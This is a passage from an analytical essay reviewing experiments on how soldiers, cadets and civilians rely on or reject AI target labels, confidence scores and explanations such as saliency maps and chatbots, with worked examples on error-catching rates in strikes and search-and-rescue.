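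The figures for rejecting correct advice seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. If half of the AI's advice was right, cadets received about 258 correct recommendations and were counted as rejecting 229. But if cadets were as accurate before the advice as in practice, only about 60 of the correct recommendations contradicted them, and they rejected about 30 of those. That is still a lot of good advice to turn down, but the experiment doesn't establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion is more common than automation bias.

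The comparison between cadets and civilians has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, with no time limit and feedback after each answer, they were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, when guessing would give 50%. The public therefore had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Military training may have protected the cadets, but their greater skill at recognising aircraft could account for some of the difference.

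### Target overlays and drone cues in virtual reality

Some displays only draw attention to an object and leave the classification to the person. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a study led by the US Army researcher Aaron Gardony, tested such displays with 41 male soldiers and analysed data from 40. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked towards them through a crowd, and they had to decide from its camouflage whether to shoot it or let it pass. The figure had a yellow box around it, a soft yellow glow or no overlay. The software also wrongly highlighted three or four civilians at a time.

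The overlays didn't change how often soldiers confused friend and enemy, which is unsurprising because they carried no information about which was which. The camouflage mattered much more. Soldiers were wrong 6.6% of the time with a pure pattern and 50% with an almost even mixture of the two sides' patterns. When unsure, they tended to decide that the figure was an enemy, and overall they misjudged 31% of friendly figures and 15% of enemy ones. A box that marks a person as worth a look doesn't protect against that tendency.

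The experiment also included a rough test for errors of omission. The soldiers had to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows, where the software drew no overlay. They reported 87.5% of them, and the overlays made little difference to that rate. However, the civilians appeared in most rounds and always in one of the same four windows, so the soldiers had learned where to look. A drone operator searching for a vehicle that the software had not marked would have a harder job.

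In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), Baker, Hinton and colleagues gave people much less time. Their 17 participants looked down on a dim virtual landscape from a simulated drone. A reticle appeared over each object, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not, and participants had 2.5 seconds to answer. They knew the AI could be wrong.

| | Cue correct | Cue incorrect |
|---|---|---|
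| Fast, less accurate AI | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Slow, more accurate AI | 90.3% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues argue that the instant cue led people to comply before looking properly, while the delayed cue let them form a view first. This is plausible, especially since people should have trusted the less accurate AI less. But the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. An experiment that varied only the delay would test the explanation directly.

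The team's earlier experiment, *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), found even lower accuracy. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time when the AI's cue was wrong and the light was poor. The published averages imply that the cue was wrong in about one trial in six, so following it was usually a good idea. To find out whether the AI did more harm than good overall, researchers would need to compare these people with others who saw no cue.

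The 2025 experiment also suggests that a second opinion may add little. The researchers combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. With correct cues the teams were right 99.0% of the time, and with incorrect cues 42.6%, slightly worse than the average individual. The same red or blue reticle had misled many of them at once. An army that asks a second operator to confirm a target should therefore show that operator the image without the first operator's label. (The researchers were mainly interested in using brain signals to recover the right answer. With those signals alone, the simulated teams reached 68.3% on the incorrect cues.)

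### Reading a confidence score

A calibrated score gives the operator *r*, the machine's accuracy, for the formula at the start of this section. But the operator also needs a realistic estimate of *q*, their own accuracy. Suppose an operator is right 72% of the time but thinks they are right only 55% of the time. If the machine gives a different label with a score of 0.6, they will switch to it, even though the machine is right in only 37% of such disagreements. An operator who overestimates their own accuracy will reject good advice.

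People can misjudge their own accuracy, particularly after a machine has misled them. In the 2025 drone task, people who felt very highly confident while looking at an incorrect cue were right only about 58% of the time. Holbrook and colleagues found a more useful pattern in the confidence students reported before hearing a robot's advice. Those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. It would therefore be better to record an operator's confidence before the label appears.

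The West Point experiment shows that a description of a machine's testing can change how much people rely on it. Responding to such a description is sensible if it is true, but the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. An army that describes a poorly tested detector as proven could make well-trained soldiers more likely to follow the detector's mistakes.

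The 2022 overlay study cites research showing that people often misread probabilities shown through colour or blur, especially if they have little experience with such graphics. It suggests showing frequencies instead. For example, a screen could show "right in 6 of 10 similar cases" rather than "0.6", if engineers had checked that figure on such cases.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested displays of this kind in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, using a version of the same camouflage task. The display marked each figure as a friend or an enemy and showed the software's uncertainty. When the camouflage was easy to tell apart, participants were more cautious about calling a figure an enemy than a friend. This caution weakened for distant figures, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance on the software.

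Relying more on the software for distant targets makes sense if it has information the operator lacks, such as data from a second sensor or a report from the ground, but not if it uses only the same blurred image. The display should show whether the software has this extra information.

Operators also need feedback to learn what a score means. Without it, they can only go by what the number seems to mean. An operator who finds out that 50 of the last 100 labels scored 0.8 were wrong will soon stop reading 0.8 as an 80% chance that the label is right.

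### Why the results differ

The rates in these experiments are not directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people changed their answers after the robot disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues also included rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, which gave participants no reason to change it. If participants were at least as accurate in the scored rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed somewhere between 18% and 35% of the public's right answers, and between 8% and 11% of the cadets'. Both ranges are well below the 53% estimated for Holbrook's students.

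The most likely reason is that Kahn's participants could check the answer, at least in the easier rounds, where the aircraft's wings and tail gave them enough to get it right. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. No experiment here compared the two situations directly, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, an operator who gets only a symbol on a map is in a worse position than one who can inspect the image behind it.

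There is better evidence that people defer more when they feel unsure. Holbrook's participants were more likely to switch when their initial confidence was low, and Gardony, Whitig and Okano's participants appeared to rely more on the software for distant figures. The Australian results are mixed. With blurred footage, the share of cadets who said incorrect labels had affected them negatively rose from 34.2% to 45.2%, but there was still no detectable effect on their decisions. Poor images probably increase reliance on labels, but 27 cadets were too few to measure by how much.

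The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for stated confidence, because Kahn and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random. But the effect appeared only among cadets, so it can't explain why the public followed wrong advice more often.

Time pressure may explain why so many people followed incorrect cues in the drone tasks, and the lack of it may have helped the Australian cadets, some of whom complained that the 20-second clips felt too long. But Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer, and they still changed their answers after most disagreements with the robot. More time won't help much if people have nothing left to examine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, but their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice.

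Training may explain why the Australian and West Point cadets followed wrong labels or advice less than the civilians did. However, the Australian labels were obviously unreliable, and the West Point cadets were better at the task to begin with. To test the effect of training, researchers could randomly assign soldiers to a course on the software's mistakes and compare them with soldiers who hadn't yet taken it.

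Seeing the software make mistakes may matter more than any course. The Australian cadets could see some of the errors on the screen and said that these destroyed their trust, while Holbrook's participants never learned when the robot was wrong. The only evidence is the cadets' own account, but the idea would be easy to test by telling half the participants in the same task the right answer after each round. If feedback does protect people, it also has to show them when the machine is right, or they may reject good labels along with bad ones. Operators in the field may get very little feedback of either kind, especially if their command counts every man killed in a strike as a combatant.

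## How operators respond when reasons are shown

Armies that show operators the reasons for a label hope the operators will reject more of the software's mistakes. But the reasons may also lead operators to approve more of the software's recommendations overall, including the mistaken ones. The largest military experiment on the question measured how often operators approved the recommendations, which can't distinguish these two effects.

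### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published *Black Box Warfare* in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a replica of an AI system that helps a military choose targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve attacks in scenarios where the intelligence came from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

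Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in a study he ran with colleagues were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. They found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

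A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says that the detailed version added three items of source data to each scenario. Officers can use source data to see what the recommendation was based on and to judge the target for themselves, so it is partly a justification, whereas a saliency map shows only what the software used. For a drone, the closest equivalent to this source data would be the full-resolution image, the infrared picture and the vehicle's track history.

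The same reader says that only the second experiment included the source data. If so, the measured effect of explanations comes from comparing two experiments, and differences between their participants could account for some of it. Opinions about the enemy also influenced approval, which the reader says was higher among participants who felt vengeful.

The gap could close without people catching more errors. Suppose half the recommendations are unsound and officers can't tell which, with or without source data. Without it, they approve 70% of recommendations from human analysts and 60% of those from the AI. If adding source data raises approval of the AI's recommendations to 70%, the aversion to AI is gone, but officers approve five more unsound strikes in every 100 that the AI recommends.

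A lower approval rate for AI also doesn't rule out automation bias. For example, officers who approved 80% of unsound human recommendations and 70% of unsound AI ones would seem averse to AI, but they would still be approving most of its mistakes. The comparison does show that these personnel didn't defer to the machine more than to their colleagues, although many legal scholars had expected them to. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers need to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the participants reject.

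The replica also differed from a drone's onboard classifier. Shereshevsky describes systems like the one it replicated as analysing large intelligence datasets to help generate decisions about strikes. A drone operator can often compare the label with a picture, but an officer reading a summary of intelligence data may have no picture to check.

### Errors caught, good advice rejected and time taken

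Three measures show whether an explanation helps an operator rely on the software appropriately:

- **Errors caught:** of the classifications that are wrong, the share the operator rejects.
- **Good advice rejected:** of the classifications that are right, the share the operator rejects.
- **Decision time:** how long the operator takes, recorded separately for right and wrong classifications.

Overall accuracy and trust ratings can both improve while the first measure gets worse. Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles as military and is right about 80 of them. Operators first check the labels against the images alone. They then check a similar set in which every label, right or wrong, has a fluent caption.

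| | Label and image | Label, image and caption |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Errors caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Good advice rejected | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 82% |
| Average decision time | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |

With captions, the operators trust the software more, decide faster and make more correct decisions. They also approve 14 wrongly labelled vehicles, compared with eight without captions. If the labels lead to strikes, the captions have made the system more dangerous to civilians.

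The operators haven't become any better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Psychologists measure that ability with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which here is

d′ = z(errors caught) − z(good advice rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without captions, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. With captions it is −0.52 − (−1.64), which is also about 1.1. The captions only made the operators readier to agree, and their accuracy rose because most of the labels were right.

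Where most labels are wrong, the same change lowers accuracy. In the earlier example, only 9.5 of the 59 flagged vehicles were military. If operators caught errors and rejected good advice at the rates in the table, the caption would cut their accuracy from 63% to 40%. Researchers who test explanations on a set where the software is usually right can therefore find that explanations raise accuracy when they would lower it in the field.

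The percentage of errors that reviewers catch also doesn't show how many they miss. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 10% of the targets are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, they miss four a year in the first case and two a day in the second.

Decision time is hard to interpret because an explanation might save time either by pointing to the feature that settles the classification or by persuading the operator to stop looking. If operators speed up equally on right and wrong labels while catching fewer errors, they have more likely stopped looking.

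### What user studies of saliency maps found

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, often made no difference, and fairly commonly made performance worse.

The results depended heavily on the task. The maps helped more often when people answered questions about the model, such as how it would classify a picture, than when they answered questions about the picture itself, such as what it showed. The maps usually helped with questions about the model when the model was wrong, but with questions about the picture they usually helped only when it was right.

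A drone operator deciding whether a vehicle is a tank is doing the second kind of task. If the pattern holds, a saliency map will mostly keep the operator from rejecting correct labels and won't help much in catching wrong ones. An engineer testing the detector before deployment is doing the first kind, and has a better chance of learning from the map that the detector relies on dirt roads. The evidence therefore supports giving saliency maps to engineers more than to operators.

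Müller also found that the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect. The experiments give little reason to expect that replacing Grad-CAM with a sharper method such as DetDSHAP would by itself improve an operator's decisions. However, few of the experiments involved targets as small as vehicles seen from the air, for which a coarse map like Grad-CAM's may be useless.

The apparent benefit of the maps also depends on what researchers compare them with. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combined experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with AI advice that came with explanations, but that the explanations were not the main reason. Researchers who compare operators given a label and a map with operators given neither may credit the map with a gain that came from the label.

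Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, made the stricter comparison and used a detector. Their 68 participants looked at street scenes from unusual driving situations and predicted how YOLOv5s, a small version of the detector that DetDSHAP explains, would behave. Huawei funded the experiment and employs one of the researchers.

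Participants did two tasks before and after training. In one, they saw the real vehicles marked with boxes and clicked on those they thought the detector would find and on anything they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In the other, they saw a vehicle the detector had found, then the same picture with noise covering part of the vehicle, and judged whether the detector's output would change.

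The training consisted of 32 pictures with the detector's correct detections in green, its misses in blue and its false alarms in red. One group could also switch to a saliency map of each picture. The results were:

| After training, did participants get better at... | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| predicting false alarms? | Yes | Yes, by a similar amount |
| judging whether covering part of a vehicle changes the output? | Yes | Yes, by a similar amount |
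| telling which vehicles the detector would miss? | No | No |
| estimating the detector's overall performance? | No | No |

Qi and colleagues think the saliency maps were redundant because people already look at the parts of a vehicle that the detector uses. They tracked participants' eyes, mapped where people looked, and ran a deletion test on the resulting maps. The eye-movement maps were about as faithful to the detector as the saliency maps. The cadets in the Australian experiment may have had a similar advantage. The Australian Army Research Centre suggests that they ignored the software's labels because they were confident in what they could see themselves.

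If this is why the maps added nothing, they should be more useful where people and detectors rely on different cues. The overhead detector in Ben Hassine's project relied on shadows and nearby buildings, and the dirt road determined the imagined farm truck's label. Qi and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about such cases, because everyone knows what a car looks like from the street. It was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

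Participants began by assuming that the detector would perform much as they did. Training corrected this assumption but did not make their estimates of its overall performance more accurate. Looking at examples one at a time, with or without maps, may not teach an operator how often a detector fails. A table of tested error rates would give that information directly.

Unlike operators, the participants also never had to decide whether a detection was correct, because the screen showed them where the real vehicles were. An operator who can predict that a detector will mistake a billboard for a truck still needs to recognise the billboard in the picture.

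### A chatbot and a dashboard for drone alerts

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether software that looked for cyberattacks on drones was right. The attacks included fake signals and floods of data meant to block communication. The software used network traffic and data about the drone's movement, so people had no image to check.

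The researchers divided 57 people with some experience of AI into three equal groups. Each person reviewed the same 20 alerts, 14 of them correct and six wrong. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second had a dashboard with charts showing which data had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it, and how altering a value affected it. The third could question a chatbot that ran the same analyses and described the results in ordinary language. The chatbot used Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024.

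The researchers designed the software's confidence scores to be useless as a guide, giving some wrong verdicts high scores and some correct ones low scores. Participants therefore had to examine the evidence to find the mistakes. They answered once before using the interface and once after.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
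| Wrong first answers corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The second and third rows show relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, two common measures of appropriate reliance. An ideal participant would score 100% on both. The dashboard and the chatbot made people better at accepting good corrections but much worse at sticking to their own correct answers.

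Both explanation groups still made more correct decisions than the group that saw only the verdict. But the software was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The chatbot group scored 71%, hardly better than that. The verdict-only group did worse because its members rejected too many correct alerts.

The figures also make it possible to estimate how many errors each group caught, provided that every decision came down to accepting or rejecting the verdict. In the chatbot group, people agreed with an average of 17.8 alerts and therefore rejected 2.2. They made 14.2 correct decisions, 0.2 more than the 14 they would have made by accepting everything. Each wrong alert rejected adds a correct decision and each correct alert rejected removes one, so they must have rejected about 1.2 wrong alerts and 1.0 correct ones. The same arithmetic for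 all three groups gives:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 6 | 1.8 (30%) | 1.8 (30%) | 1.2 (20%) |
| Good advice rejected, of 14 | 3.4 (24%) | 1.0 (7%) | 1.0 (7%) |
| d′ (rough estimate) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

On these estimates, the dashboard made people better at telling good alerts from bad ones, because they stopped rejecting good alerts without catching fewer errors. With the chatbot, people also stopped rejecting good alerts, but they caught a third fewer errors. Even with the dashboard, people missed 70% of the software's errors.

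The dashboard group caught as many errors as the group without explanations, even though its members abandoned more of their correct first answers, possibly because some of them first accepted a wrong alert and then rejected it after studying the charts. Relative self-reliance doesn't count these corrections, which is a reason to also report the simple share of errors caught.

Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard, at 4.10 against 3.90. Their trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.20, so a survey alone would not have revealed that the chatbot users were catching fewer mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues think the chatbot's coherent prose made its account easier to accept without checking the data, whereas the dashboard kept the raw numbers in view. The difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the difference between having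 explanations and not having them, because each group had only 19 people and the statistical tests compared all three groups at once.

Some of this probably applies to target classifications. A vision-language model that describes a vehicle's turret and tracks also turns evidence into fluent prose, and operators may accept the prose instead of looking for the turret. The exact rates won't apply, because people can recognise many vehicles at a glance, which hardly anyone can do with an attack in a table of network data. The participants were also reviewing past incidents, so they didn't have to decide before a vehicle drove out of view. An operator with a clear image might resist a false description better than they did, but one with only a blurred crop might do no better.

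Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that users have to think before they can agree. For example, the system might not let users confirm an alert until they had matched the chatbot's claim to a specific pattern in a chart. Asking users for their own answer first is evidently not enough, because participants in this study and Holbrook's had given one, and many still abandoned it when it was right.

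### Explanations that make checking easier

In another set of experiments, explanations did help people catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. People also relied on wrong answers less when they could earn more money for being right.

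A maze suits this kind of explanation unusually well because someone who sees a proposed route can trace it and notice if it runs into a wall. The explanation contains everything needed to check the answer, which is true of few explanations of a target classification. A saliency map that highlights the front of a vehicle doesn't make it much easier to decide whether the vehicle is a tank, because the operator still has to recognise what is there.

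Some other displays would save the operator more work. If the software classifies an object as a tank because of its gun, the screen could show an enlarged image of the supposed gun next to a view of the same spot from a second angle. An operator could then see in a few seconds if it was actually a pole. A statement that the truck came from an ammunition depot could link to the video of it leaving. The source data in the Israeli experiment might help in the same way if officers could check it against something else.

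By the same argument, explanations should do little when checking is already easy or when it stays difficult even with them. Qi and colleagues' participants could already see the cars, and the people reviewing network alerts still had many values to interpret after reading the charts. The argument would fit both results, but neither experiment varied the effort of checking, so it remains a hypothesis for drone operators.

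### Looking for a missing person

In search and rescue, a missing person can die if the operator rejects a correct detection, whereas accepting a false one wastes the team's time. An interface that makes people more willing to agree with the software could therefore help rescuers, even if it would be dangerous in a strike.

Suppose a detector marks 100 places on a hillside, five of which really contain people, and the team takes 10 minutes to visit each place it accepts. If volunteers accepted and rejected detections at the rates estimated from the cyberattack experiment, the results would be:

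| | People reached, of 5 | False alarms visited, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 3.8 | 67 |
| Dashboard | 4.6 | 67 |
| Chatbot | 4.6 | 76 |

The chatbot would help the team reach 0.8 more people than the label alone, but it would add about an hour and a half of visits. Many teams would accept the extra time, unless the delay put someone else at risk. The dashboard would give the same benefit without the extra visits. If the 100 marks were instead vehicles that an army might attack, the chatbot's extra false alarms would mean about nine more civilian vehicles approved as targets.

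An explanation can also lead a searcher to reject a correct detection. Suppose the detector finds a hiker mostly hidden by leaves, and the saliency map highlights a small patch of the hiker's red jacket. A volunteer who has learned to dismiss detections when the map highlights background may mistake the patch for autumn foliage. Searchers should probably go at once if the map reveals a recognisable person, but take another picture rather than rule the place out if it highlights something unclear.

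Venkat and Anjali calculated a rate of 77 false detections a minute for their system. Reading an explanation for each, at two seconds apiece, would take more than two and a half minutes for every minute of flight. Volunteers could ask for an explanation only when the cropped image leaves them unsure, since they don't need a heat map to recognize a bush in a clear picture.

None of this helps rescuers find people the detector missed. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that studying examples of its misses may not help either, so rescuers still need warnings about conditions in which the detector fails, such as darkness.

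A trial with volunteers hidden at known places would show whether explanations help in practice. Researchers could count how many volunteers each search team found, how many correct detections it dismissed, and how long it took to reach each person. They would need to hide some volunteers where the detector is likely to miss them, such as in deep shade, because a team that trusts its software more may spend less time searching places the software left unmarked.
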